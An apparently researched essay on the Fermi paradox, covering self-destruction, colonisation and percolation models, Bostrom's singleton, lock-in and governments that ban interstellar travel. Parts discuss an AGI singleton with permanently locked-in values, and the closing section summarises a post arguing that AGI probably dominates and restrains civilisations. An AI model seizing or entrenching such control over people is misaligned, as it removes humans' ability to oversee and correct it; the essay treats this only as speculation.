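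Life on Earth survived every one of these disasters, but that record is weak evidence that life is tough. Rönn explains why with a story about 10 billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem. A gene for reckless consumption keeps arising, and his figures imply that it destroys about a sixth of the remaining rooms in each generation. After 126 generations one room is left, and its inhabitants see only a long record of survival. The story is not evidence that life is fragile, and Rönn says he does not know how likely the hypothesis is.

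When a reader asked for the best argument against the hypothesis, Rönn named the diversity of life as one of the strongest. If life is varied enough, a self-destructive mutant is unlikely to kill all of it, and standard equations for competing populations suggest that the survivors settle into a new balance. In *Replicators, Gods and Buddhist Cosmology*, Rönn (2025) adds this to the hypothesis by treating biodiversity as a planet's capacity to absorb shocks. He also notes that if life starts easily, it could begin again after a total extinction, but only while the planet's star remains suitable.

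Diversity protects life much better than it protects a civilisation. Bacteria deep underground would survive a nuclear war or an engineered plague, but their survival would not save the species that caused it. An intelligent species confined to one planet, with one connected economy, has little of the diversity that would protect it. Settling other stars would provide more, if the species did so before destroying itself. At Sotos's risk of one in a thousand a year, only about one species in a million would last the 13,800 years that expansionists need to become half the population in the earlier example. But expansionists could leave long before then, and a few departures might be enough to save the species.

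Both predictions fit the final exam argument, which requires only that species without control of their evolution either die out or become visible. Rönn also offers a reason, besides dangerous technology, why such species should die out. But his hypothesis covers all of evolution, including the billions of years before intelligence. If life on most inhabited planets dies out during that time, hardly any species reach the exam, and the silence needs no further explanation.

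A third outcome, in which evolution gets stuck, is more troublesome. Rönn calls these cases "traps", as distinct from "landmines", which kill. Short strands of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, copy themselves faster than long ones, so in a simple mixture they can take over and prevent anything complex from developing. Life on Earth was single-celled for most of its history, and during that time its evolution was uncontrolled and it was invisible from other stars. An intelligent species might get stuck too, for instance if competition on its planet favoured groups that gave up resource-intensive technology. It would then last for a long time without controlling its evolution or becoming visible.

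Haqq-Misra and Baum argued that rapidly growing civilisations may collapse and leave only slow ones, and they cited the Kung San of the Kalahari as a society that can sustain slow growth. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, replies that the Kung San did not settle the Earth, whereas Western societies spread over much of it without collapsing first. That is a fair point about the past few centuries, but a few centuries is a short time in which to test whether rapid expansion can last.

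### Why one exception might be enough

A species that avoids destroying itself might still stay at home. The usual reply, following Hart, is that a single expanding group would be enough. Wright and colleagues called overlooking this the "monocultural fallacy", and *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) repeats the charge.

If each of n civilisations independently has a chance p of producing such a group, the chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, the chance that all of them stay at home is 37 percent for 1,000 civilisations, but only about one in 22,000 for 10,000 civilisations. The reply therefore works only if there are many civilisations and their choices are independent. It fails if one cause keeps all of them at home.

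Vallstrom proposes such a cause. Extra resources bring less and less benefit, so rich societies gain little by taking more and have the means to cooperate. He argues that evolution favours cooperation under these conditions, among artificial and living minds alike, and that old societies may have no incentive to colonise whole galaxies. He thinks they would be able to, since by his own algorithm settling the Milky Way would take about 500,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light.

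His evidence mostly concerns human well-being and generosity, but selection depends on the number of descendants. A group that gets almost no satisfaction from its hundredth star can still raise children there, so one group that keeps expanding seems enough to defeat the explanation. This reply fails if the cooperative majority can find such groups and stop them, or if cooperation is so useful that groups without it never build starships.

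### Travel costs and stalled frontiers

High costs alone might not keep every group from travelling to other stars, since a rich or determined one may pay what others will not. Sagan and Newman argued that long-lived civilisations must have low population growth and would therefore spread slowly, perhaps needing longer than the age of the Galaxy to fill it. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues object that crowding is a poor predictor of migration, because sending people to other stars would hardly relieve it and most human migrations probably had other motives.

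McInnes, whose work Wiley discusses, showed that emigration offers little relief from population growth. After 8,000 years, a population growing by 1 percent a year would have spread 300 light-years and could no longer expand fast enough to keep up with its growth, even at the speed of light. Wiley calculated that if expansion were limited to 5 percent of light speed, this would happen after 7,000 years and 15 light-years, in a region with only 52 stars. The civilisation would then have to slow its growth or collapse. Wiley thinks that many would slow down in time, as humanity appears to be doing, and could then continue to expand steadily.

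By contrast, if no machine can work after thousands of years in space, that physical limit will apply to every civilisation, however determined. Walters and colleagues estimated in 1980 that a 1,000-year limit on travel time would restrict each civilisation to about ten additional star systems. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that a ceiling on technology could explain the silence, but they see no theoretical reason to expect one.

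Expansion might also begin and then stall. Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, assumed that ships have a maximum range and that each colony soon develops its own culture, which has a probability P of founding further colonies. Mathematicians call this a percolation problem, after the way liquid seeps through a porous material. Below a critical value of P, colonisers always end up enclosed by colonies that have stopped expanding. Above it, colonisation can continue forever but still leaves empty pockets. Wiley reports that Landis set P at one third and gave each colony about five neighbours.

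In this model one exception is not enough, because a colony that wants to expand may have no empty star within reach. The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, though. Wiley let colonies die or occasionally change their minds, either of which could open gaps in the barrier, and colonists filled the whole space in his simulations. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) objects that colonies would send out far more than five probes and could return to places they had missed. With the range of 100 light-years it considers, each colony near the Sun would have almost 10,000 neighbours, and expansion would stall only if fewer than about one colony in several thousand were colonisers.

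Stars also move, so a stalled frontier could restart when a suitable star drifted within range. If ships could travel only 10 light-years and only one star in a hundred were worth settling, this would happen about every 1.4 million years by Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues' formula, or thousands of times during the Galaxy's history. Their simulations are still consistent with an unvisited Earth, because settlements that die out can leave the Galaxy only partly settled, with large empty regions around long-lived clusters of settled stars.

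An empty region around Earth explains the lack of visitors better than it explains the silence. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (2014) describes some simulations with voids up to 30 light-years across and others with no voids, and leaves the question open. Telescopes can see much further than 30 light-years, so they could still detect loud colonies beyond such a void. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) lists range limits, population control and cultural forces among the factors that simple colonisation models omit, but still defends them as useful models.

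Landis's barrier would hold much better if its colonies blocked passing ships instead of merely staying at home. They would then be deciding which variants could spread, and if they could do so indefinitely, the species would no longer be evolving without control.

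## What a species would need in order to control its own evolution

The final exam argument needs control that lasts. A colony that turned away passing ships for a few centuries would control which variants spread only during those centuries. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) works out in detail what lasting control would take, although he was not writing about the silence. He wanted to challenge the comfortable belief that evolution, having produced minds, language and science, will go on producing things that people value.

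### Two futures that competition could produce

Bostrom imagines that people learn to scan human brains and run them as software. In his first scenario, these "uploads" learn to split mental abilities into modules and trade them. An upload that needs arithmetic rents a better arithmetic module, later rents one for language, and finally hires an "executive" module to make its decisions. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves may enjoy it, but they are less efficient and lose ground to the others. The result could be a rich, complex economy in which nothing is conscious.

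In the second scenario the workers remain conscious, but competition rewards only drab, repetitive labour, and humour, love, art and play disappear. These activities helped human ancestors reproduce, partly by advertising health or status. Uploads may not need to attract mates, and an auditor could verify their qualities more efficiently than any display could.

People today seem free of such pressure, but Bostrom thinks this is temporary. Many couples have far fewer children than they could support because human desires have not adapted to modern conditions. Children also take years to grow up, whereas an upload could copy itself almost instantly. If uploads doubled every week, one upload would become more than 8 billion in 33 weeks. No economy could grow that fast, so average income would fall until few uploads could afford to copy themselves, and small differences in efficiency would then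 matter a great deal.

Neither scenario ends in extinction. A civilisation of mindless modules might last as long as any other and be just as visible from other stars. Bostrom's argument therefore gives little reason to think that species without control die out, and is useful to the final exam argument mainly because it shows what control would require.

His conclusion also depends on the fitness landscape, meaning which traits lead to more copies in which circumstances, and Bostrom sees no strong reason to think it favours either dystopia. For example, modules from different minds might never work well together. Whole, human-like minds might then be the most efficient kind, and competition would preserve them without anyone's help.

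### Why Bostrom thinks it takes a singleton

Suppose the landscape is unfavourable. Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and their pastimes "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. If the two groups start at equal size and outsourcers make 110 copies for every 100 that eudaemonic agents make, outsourcers will outnumber eudaemonic agents 117 to one after 50 rounds of copying. Individuals cannot prevent this by choosing the eudaemonic life, because those who choose it leave fewer copies. Even if outsourcers respect the property of eudaemonic agents, those agents will own a shrinking share of the total, and outsourcers will take most of what nobody owned at the start, including other stars.

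One remedy would be to stop dangerous variants from arising. Uploads could check every copy against the original, and engineers could encrypt a machine's instructions so that almost any random change would destroy it. But new traits also appear when minds learn, grow, adopt ideas or combine modules, and preventing that might require a society in which nobody is allowed to experiment. And some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if they could. Bostrom therefore thinks prevention can only supplement other measures.

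The alternative is to change the fitness function, which determines how many copies each trait leads to. A government could tax outsourcing and give the money to eudaemonic agents. In the example above, moving 5 of the outsourcers' 110 to an equally large eudaemonic group leaves both groups at 105, so neither outgrows the other. Bostrom prefers a tax to a ban because a tax would let outsourcing continue where it is most useful. He doubts that a free market would protect eudaemonic agents by itself. Stronger groups might rob them or influence the laws, their own values might drift, and everyone who wanted conscious life to continue could leave others to pay for it.

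A single country could not keep this up. It would grow at the rate of 105 while a neighbour made up entirely of outsourcers grew at 110, and after 50 rounds the neighbour would be ten times as large. The tax would stop selection among citizens but not among countries. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as a single highest authority that can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its territory.

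A singleton can be a state, such as a democratic world government or a dictatorship, but Bostrom's examples also include a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. A war might produce one if minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance and prove it by letting others scan them. Almost any arrangement that reliably stopped unwanted competition everywhere would count as a singleton, so Bostrom's conclusion is less surprising than it sounds. His argument does rule out control by one country among many, or by people who each simply decide to live well.

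### Assadi's three conditions

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, whether the result is good or bad. The spread of farming is a past example. Early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, although nobody had chosen this for humanity.

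Competition may be stronger than modern experience suggests, because technology now changes so quickly that the most competitive institutions have no time to displace the rest before conditions change again. If technology eventually stops advancing, Assadi thinks selection may have time to favour those institutions. World government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong advantage for defence over attack might prevent an evolutionary future.

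A world government could use its monopoly on force to forbid practices that benefit individuals but have results nobody wants. It might form by agreement or by conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, and Assadi suggests that a similar burst of growth might raise China's or the United States' share from about 15 percent to 95. Political units have tended to grow larger over history, but no government has ever ruled the whole world. If one did, it could still choose badly or collapse. Even a million years of world government would be a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable.

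Multilateral coordination can work without a central power. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each day, every boat moved to the next spot, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. States find this harder, partly because they hide their strength from each other and partly because they cannot bind themselves to keep promises. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60 percent of the disputed resources, but those resources would make it stronger, and it could then demand the rest.

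Technology might help, for example through reliable lie detectors or "treaty bots", robots that rivals build together to enforce an agreement. It can also help cheats. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that would pass inspection as an honest tool for verifying nuclear disarmament while secretly helping one side. The winning program could wrongly identify an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a state could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

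If defence is much stronger than attack, a group can ignore its competitors and live as it likes. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans did so until farmers had ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, which would protect each group completely from the others. That is far too late to explain the silence we observe now, when the universe is less than 14 billion years old.

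Defence is also the only one of the three that offers a clear alternative to a singleton, since a sufficiently stable system of multilateral coordination would itself be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. But defence protects only the group that has it and doesn't stop others from spreading. Expansionists could still outnumber everyone else and make the species visible. The final exam argument depends on control over the whole species, which strong defences alone do not provide.

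Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound. Write W for world government, M for strong multilateral coordination and D for strong defensive advantage:

$$P(\text{evolutionary future}) \geq P(\text{no } W) \times P(\text{no } M \mid \text{no } W) \times P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } W, \text{no } M)$$

Someone who puts each of these probabilities at one half must accept at least a 12.5 percent chance of an evolutionary future, assuming humanity avoids extinction and a takeover by uncontrolled AI. If the three probabilities are equal, each must be about 21 percent or less for the bound to fall below 1 percent. Assadi does not defend any particular estimate. The true chance could be much higher than the bound, because a world government might exist for a while and then collapse, or might never try to restrain competition.

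### Keeping control for a billion years

A species that gains control also has to keep it. Lock-in is a state in which a set of values or institutions can maintain itself indefinitely. *What is lock-in* reproduces a definition by the physicist Jess Riedel that connects this to Bostrom's idea of a singleton. Under that definition, an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they do not change over time. Assadi takes AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than humans can.

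*AGI and Lock-in*, by Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman (dated October 2022 by Forethought), argues that such AI could make extremely long-lasting institutions possible. Assadi, who cites the paper, gives several reasons. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, and because writing never captures everything its authors meant. AI systems need not age, and a civilisation could copy its decision-makers and restore an earlier version if their goals drifted.

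Digital error correction would protect the record of those goals. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of every bit and regularly restores the majority version. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of being corrupted between checks, two or more will be corrupted about three times in a million. With five copies, the majority is wrong only if at least three are corrupted, which happens about once in 100 million. Random damage therefore need not limit how long the goals last. A singleton would also have no rival to overthrow it or force it to change to keep up.

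Sotos's half-life calculation applies to losing control too. If the yearly chance p of losing it never changes, an even chance of keeping it for a billion years requires

$$p = 1 - 0.5^{1/10^9} \approx \frac{0.693}{10^9} \approx 7 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about 7 in 10 billion. A 99 percent chance of success would require about one in 100 billion. No track record could establish this in a reasonable time. A thousand years without a failure would be enough to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only yearly risks above about 3 in 1,000, which is some 4 million times too high. A species would have to rely on understanding why its safeguards work.

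The target is more achievable than it looks, because not every dangerous variant escapes. Suppose one arises every year, and five independent safeguards each miss one in 100. Together they would miss one in 10 billion, so a variant would escape once every 10 billion years on average, which is good enough. The hard part is making the safeguards independent. Identical safeguards would miss the same variants, and copying that protects values from random damage also preserves any mistakes in them. Error correction can keep a goal's wording intact for a billion years, but it can't determine how the goal applies in a situation its authors never imagined.

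Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, considers lock-in one of the weakest parts of his own case that this century may be the most important in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". The arguments about copying and error correction make long-lasting control more plausible, but they do not give a value for p.

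Even odds of each species keeping control would not be enough for the final exam argument. If ten species each gained control a billion years ago and each had an even chance of keeping it, the chance that all ten still have it is one in 1,024. To raise that chance to one in two, each species' yearly risk of losing control would have to be below about 7 in 100 billion. The argument still holds if some species lose control and go extinct, but a loss of control that leads to visible expansion would end the silence.

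### Governing settlements light-years apart

Settling other stars protects a species from disasters on one planet but makes it harder to govern. Torres, a philosopher, argues in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* that settlers would diverge in body, mind and ideology until they could hardly understand one another. Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replies that distance matters less than Torres suggests. Communication delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System are trivial, he argues, and delays of years or decades between nearby stars would resemble those in ancient empires, especially if people lived much longer. Only delays of millennia or more would cause some of the trouble Torres describes.

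That may be right about messages, but enforcement also needs ships. If rebels leave a settlement 100 light-years from the capital and fly outward at half the speed of light, the news takes 100 years to reach the capital. Ships sent immediately at 80 percent of light speed catch up 600 years after the rebels left, 300 light-years beyond the settlement. By then the rebels may have founded colonies along the way. If both sides have equally fast ships, the pursuers never catch up.

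Ćirković also expects the defenders of a star system to have an overwhelming advantage over attackers from another star. He uses this to argue that interstellar wars would be rare, but the same advantage would also make central control harder, because a settlement that abandoned the common laws would be safe from attack by those that still obeyed them.

The settlers would therefore have to carry the means of enforcement with them. Bostrom proposes giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, including a law that any offspring must share this desire. Each settlement would then police itself, but the arrangement could fail at any of them. If there are 100 settlements and they fail independently, a 50% chance that none escapes control over a billion years requires each to have a yearly risk of failure of about 7 in a trillion. With a settlement at each of the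 Milky Way's 100 billion stars, the figure is about 7 in 10²¹.

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) considers catastrophes that a single settlement could inflict on a whole galaxy, for example by releasing self-replicating weapons. Stone argues that however small the chance is for each star system, such a catastrophe becomes practically certain given enough systems and enough time.

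This follows if the risk stays constant or has a lower limit, but Bostrom's proposal also requires safety standards to improve with technology, so that the chance of defection keeps falling towards zero. If the combined yearly risk keeps halving, the species has at least an even chance of never losing control as long as the starting risk multiplied by the halving time in years is no more than about 0.48. A starting risk of one in 10,000 a year would have to halve at least every 4,800 years. Safety must also improve faster than the number of settlements grows, and no one knows whether some risks have a lower limit.

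Stone's solution is a government that travels with or ahead of the settlers, knows every route to catastrophe, sees everyone who might take one and has the power to stop them. Stone compares this to creating God and admits that it sounds authoritarian. Controlling evolution is somewhat less demanding than preventing every galaxy-wide catastrophe, which allows no failures. A species could control its evolution even if dangerous variants arose, as long as it stopped them before they spread too far.

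Stone wants to ban interstellar travel until the problem of governance is solved, because control is easier to arrange before anyone leaves. Slow early missions might not ruin this plan, since faster ships could overtake them and offer the settlers a place in the system. Caleb, a philosopher and the author of *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), would delay any effectively irreversible colonisation until people have demonstrated robust safeguards against suffering. Bostrom notes that a singleton could postpone wide expansion until it could keep itself stable.

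Even a singleton that controlled its colonists would again face outside competition if it met another civilisation, and the final exam argument assumes that many intelligent species have existed. Assadi credits Finnveden with pointing out that this problem recurs at every such meeting. To avoid it, the surviving species would have to stay too far apart to compete, or make lasting agreements with one another.

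### The case against control

Some objections to control concern whether it would last, and others whether anyone should want it. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), Hanson questions whether it would last. Some systems innovate and grow over time, while others decay and die, and he suggests that global governance might make the world as a whole more likely to decay. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's related worry that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its rulers might even prefer stagnation, since avoiding all change is easier than working out which changes threaten them.

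A singleton could still use competition where it helps. Assadi notes that businesses could compete for customers, and politicians for votes, in a future that people had chosen. Bostrom thinks a singleton could allow experiments and intervene if one turned dangerous. But experiments also produce new variants that might escape its control. The singleton would have to catch nearly every dangerous result for as long as it lasts, or forbid experiments and risk decay.

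The most obvious moral objection to a singleton is tyranny, and Bostrom accepts that creating one could increase the risk of permanent worldwide oppression. Assadi suggests that promoting multilateral coordination may be safer than promoting world government. Ćirković argues that attempts to impose uniformity, such as religious persecution and Stalin's purges, caused the greatest evils in history, and he thinks all realistic singletons may be morally repugnant. Bostrom answers that a singleton could be minimal, leaving harmless variants alone and taxing most of the others instead of banning them. That meets the objection about uniformity fairly well, but a minimal government with no outside enemies could still become harsh. Tyranny doesn't undermine the final exam argument, though, because an oppressed species could keep control of its evolution for as long as a free one could.

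A government could also be competent, stable and mistaken. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson calls a capable world government with bad values the most worrying scenario. An incompetent one would at least be more likely to fall apart and give others another chance. He also fears that a world government might forbid interstellar expansion. People could try to correct their values before making them permanent, as Stone recommends, or leave a way to change them later. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which an upload that plans to alter itself gives a trusted copy the power to reverse the change within a set time. The copy can undo an alteration that the original would have rejected, but it cannot recognise a mistake that they both already share.

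## Whether a species in control would stay quiet

A species without control of its evolution may spread even if only a few of its members want to. Control lets whoever makes the species' decisions keep it at home, but doesn't give them a reason to. The final exam argument depends on such a reason, because a species that took control and then built on a huge scale around thousands of stars would be as easy to see as one driven by competition.

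### Governments that forbid anyone to leave

The best reason for expecting quiet comes from *Two Types of Future Filters*, a post on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson asks what could still stop humanity from becoming visible across space and concludes that most disasters could not. Earth can support life for about another 1.5 billion years. Even if a disaster killed nearly all animals and plants, the survivors would probably still have complex cells and sex. Their descendants would have time to evolve big brains again, so the disaster would only delay expansion.

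Hanson describes such disasters as cases of too little coordination, since a world government might have prevented them. But a world government could also coordinate too much. If it ruled only one star system, it might fear that colonists would escape its control and together become more powerful than it. It might then ban starships, or the technology needed to build them, for as long as life lasted. Drake lists a similar explanation for the absence of aliens, that civilisations refuse to support colonies because the colonies might later attack them. Hanson called such a ban "not a terribly likely scenario", but the death of all life on Earth also seemed unlikely to him, and the two worried him about equally.

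A tyrant and a cautious democracy could both have this fear, so a species need not be wise or peaceful to share it. A ban would also be easier to enforce than laws for distant colonies, because every ship has to leave from the home system.

By late July 2026 Hanson had become more worried about governments than about disasters. *Our Likely Future Filter* describes four endpoints for humanity:

1. Relatively free expeditions settle other stars, and their descendants fill the galaxy with varied, competing cultures.
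2. A catastrophe is so severe that no new civilisation arises in the half billion years for which Earth can still support advanced life.
3. Expeditions leave, but Earth's government permanently prevents them from challenging it or starting a new round of cultural evolution.
4. A permanent world government stops anyone from leaving.

Hanson considers the second endpoint hard to reach, the third very unlikely, and the fourth the largest part of the Great Filter that humanity still faces. Governments have been growing more capable and centralised, and he expects this to continue even if civilisation collapses and recovers, or if human-level AI comes to dominate society. Once there is nothing left to invent, a world government would no longer need to be flexible. It would only have to maintain its abilities and its hold on Earth.

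Hanson counts the fourth endpoint as a failure, but under the final exam argument it is a pass, because the species has survived and controls its own evolution. The disagreement is about what is worth wanting, and the sky would look the same either way. But a species that never leaves its planet dies when the planet becomes uninhabitable, so to keep passing it would at least have to move elsewhere in its own system.

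In the comments on Hanson's post, one reader doubted that any government could last half a billion years, since ancient Egypt lasted only 3,000 to 4,000. Another thought Hanson contradicted himself by believing that cultures decay without competition while expecting a world government with no competitors to remain stable for that long. Hanson replied that a stable government might appear only after civilisation had risen and fallen many times.

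That answer creates a new difficulty, because each new civilisation is also another chance for colonists to get away. As another comment in the discussion points out, a galaxy full of colonists cannot be undone. Suppose that each civilisation has a chance *a* of producing a permanent government and a chance *b* of sending out free colonists, and that the cycle repeats until one of these happens. The chance that it ends with colonists is

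$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

If the two are equally likely, half of all such planets eventually send out colonists.

### Slow growth and steady economies

Limits on population might keep a species quiet without any ban on travel. Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, which appeared in the journal *Icarus* in 1981, used equations that biologists apply to the spread of animals and advantageous genes. The population of each world grows until it reaches the most that the world can support. Full worlds deep inside the settled region need nearly all their resources for upkeep, so only worlds near the frontier send out colonists. The frontier then advances at a steady speed of about

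$$v \approx \sqrt{D\gamma}, \qquad D = \frac{\psi\,(\Delta x)^2}{6}$$

where γ is the yearly population growth rate, ψ is the fraction of the population that emigrates each year, and Δx is the distance between habitable systems. D measures how quickly people disperse.

Newman and Sagan set growth at 0.01 percent a year and the distance at about 10 light-years. They imagined a planet like Earth launching one ship of 10,000 people every century, an emigration rate of about one person in 100 million each year. The frontier then moves about 4 light-years every million years, more slowly than the Voyager spacecraft. Faster ships would barely speed this up, because most of the delay is the wait for colonies to grow. At 0.01 percent a year, 10,000 settlers take about 138,000 years to become 10 billion.

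On these figures, the nearest civilisation would need more than 30 million years to reach Earth, and would settle over 200,000 planetary systems on the way. With strictly zero population growth, it would need 13 billion years, about the age of the universe. The 30-million-year figure is more sensitive to the emigration rate than Newman and Sagan suggest. If people left at the rate at which Europeans emigrated to North America in the eighteenth century, their formula gives about 700,000 years. They thought such a rate far too expensive between stars. By contrast, *SETI & Technosignatures* summarises a model with moving stars in which a civilisation readily fills the Milky Way under conservative assumptions about ship speed and launch frequency.

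Slow growth explains the absence of young civilisations better than the absence of old ones, and the final exam argument is about species that last. At 4 light-years per million years, a species that spread for a billion years would occupy a region about 4,000 light-years in radius. Fewer than 200 such species, evenly spaced, would cover the Galaxy's whole disc. Newman and Sagan accept that civilisations this old could have reached Earth, but suggest that their motives would have changed completely by then.

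One possible reason for a species to stay quiet is that it has abolished ageing. It would then need very strict limits on births, and its members would have far more life to lose in a dangerous voyage. If caution were inherited, natural selection might favour it until the whole species was committed to staying home. This argument assumes that cautious and adventurous people have equally many children. Settlers who found an empty planet could have many more than people living under strict birth limits at home, so selection might favour the settlers despite the danger. To stay quiet, the species would again need a government that could stop them from leaving.

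In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) argue instead that limited resources would allow only slow-growing civilisations to survive. But they do not expect the survivors to be silent. These civilisations could still broadcast radio signals and send out small, long-lived probes, and Haqq-Misra and Baum recommend searching the Solar System for objects of about 10 metres or less. They also admit that the limit to growth might be much larger than a planet, so that a civilisation might safely grow until it had settled its whole planetary system.

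*The Grass of the Universe* (2024) comes closer to supporting the final exam argument. It infers that lasting civilisations would keep their economies steady or shrinking, and might be too busy protecting their planets to do anything spectacular. However, a steady economy can be any size. A species could stop growing after surrounding its star with solar collectors, and would then remain visible for as long as it maintained them.

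A species could also limit growth on each world while still settling new ones. Wiley discusses a civilisation that allows exponential growth at its frontier but caps it wherever resources run short. Such a civilisation would fill the Galaxy in a few million years without overcrowding any of its worlds.

### Why control might make a species louder

A species has most reason to fear its colonists if its control ends at the edge of its own system. If it could send out colonists who would obey its basic laws forever, as Bostrom proposes, they would be no threat, and Hanson's third endpoint would be achievable. Hanson thinks this is too hard, and he may be right. But the final exam argument already requires species to keep control for hundreds of millions of years or more. Many of the methods that might make this possible, such as copying trusted decision-makers and correcting errors in their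 goals, would also help keep colonists loyal. Better control therefore weakens the best reason for staying at home.

A species that could expand safely would have good reasons to do so, including protection. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018) describes a "stabilization" solution, based on von Hoerner's work, in which a lasting civilisation must guard against astronomical and geological dangers as well as its own growth. Even a civilisation that stays small to limit its growth would have reason to set up a second home before its star dies. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* adds scientific observation and the preservation of life and knowledge as reasons to expand, and notes that a few modest probes could be very valuable to anyone who cares about these.

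Rivals are another reason to expand. If a species in control stays at one star, a species without control might arise nearby, spread through thousands of systems and arrive with far greater resources. A government determined never to face outside competition might therefore want to occupy the surrounding space first. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) assumes that mature civilisations have solved their coordination problems, expand over large volumes and can hold them against others. It suggests that they are unseen because they lie dormant until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. Such a species would have control and a vast territory, but it would be quiet because of its plan to wait rather than because of its control.

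Hanson hopes for a kind of control that would lead to expansion. In *The End of Culture*, posted a day before he described the four endpoints, he proposes to "replace accidental variation and selection of culture with deliberate steering". One goal he suggests for this steering is to have a million people living in space soon. He thinks better government could speed humanity towards free colonisation if it served adaptive values, which help a culture survive and spread, or towards a permanent ban on colonisation if it served other values.

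Some of Hanson's readers doubted that anyone would pay for a slow and dangerous voyage. One wrote that people have not even settled the deep ocean as insurance against asteroids, and that colonists would wait years for every message from home. Someone replied that starships could become much cheaper over thousands of years. Another reader argued that a civilisation might achieve enormous welfare without expanding, and someone answered that a world government might use this same logic to ban expansion.

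Control could lead a species to stay quiet or to expand visibly. It prevents a minority from leaving against everyone else's wishes, which makes quiet more likely. But if those in charge want to expand, they can devote a whole planetary system to it, and nobody can stop them. They might expand discreetly, with machines that use little energy, but control alone wouldn't make them do so.

### How rare the exceptions must be

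A species' control over its own evolution answers only part of the "monocultural fallacy" objection, which Nautilus' *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox* also raises. Such control can explain why all members of one species stay home, but not why every species would make the same choice or why none would ever change its mind.

Suppose that 1,000 species have survived and taken control, and that each has a 90 percent chance of staying quiet. On average 100 of them would be loud. If they choose independently, the chance that all 1,000 stay quiet is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁶. For total silence to be as likely as not, the chance p that any one of them is loud must satisfy

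$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.5, \qquad p \approx 0.07\%$$

About 99.93 percent of species in control must therefore stay quiet, and even 99 percent would not be enough. In Hanson's story of repeated civilisations, a permanent government would have to be about 1,400 times as likely as an escape each time.

These figures cover a species' whole history. If the 1,000 species have each been in control for a billion years, each one's chance of becoming loud in a given year must be below about 7 in 10 trillion. A species could become loud while still in control, through a vote or a change of mind by its rulers, and one such decision in a billion years would be enough. So each species must lock in its policy of staying quiet, as well as its power to decide.

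The requirement becomes stricter if travel between galaxies is possible. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, probes travelling at half the speed of light could already have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies. If each of those galaxies held just one surviving species old enough to have sent probes, then for there to be an even chance that none did, each species' chance of sending them would have to be less than about 1 in 4 million.

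Astronomers might miss some loud species, which makes the requirement easier to meet. If they would have noticed only one loud species in a hundred, each of the 1,000 species could have a 7 percent chance of being loud, and the odds of silence would still be even. There might also be far fewer survivors. If there were ten, each could have a 6.7 percent chance of being loud with the same odds of silence, so it would nearly be enough for survivors to "typically" stay quiet. But if thousands of species arose and only ten survived, extinction would explain most of the silence, and control would explain very little.

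The numbers would matter much less if a single cause kept every species at home. Fear of being outgrown by colonists is a good candidate, because it could arise in almost any species with a single government. But it would have to stop nearly all of them. If, on average, just one government in 1,000 found a way to make colonists loyal or did not mind being outgrown, the chance that 1,000 species would all stay silent would be less than even.

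An old civilisation might instead force the others to be quiet. Newman and Sagan mention the possibility of a "Codex Galactica", a set of unbreakable rules against colonising or contacting inhabited planets. A power able to enforce broader rules might ban visible expansion altogether. Then only the first species to spread through the Galaxy would have to prefer quiet. But the later species would not fully control their own evolution, because an outside power would decide how far they could spread. The silence would depend mostly on that power's preferences.

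### Domination by machines

*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that AI keeps civilisations quiet. It argues that either humanity is first or something universal prevents civilisations like ours from having a large effect on the cosmos. It accepts that humanity may be early, but considers being first a much narrower possibility. Building on a large scale in space requires enormous computing power for design, robotics and planning. Anyone with that much computing power has a strong economic reason to build AGI, so AGI arrives before the civilisation becomes visible. The post concludes that AGI probably restrains civilisations, since humans seem very unlikely to restrain themselves for long.

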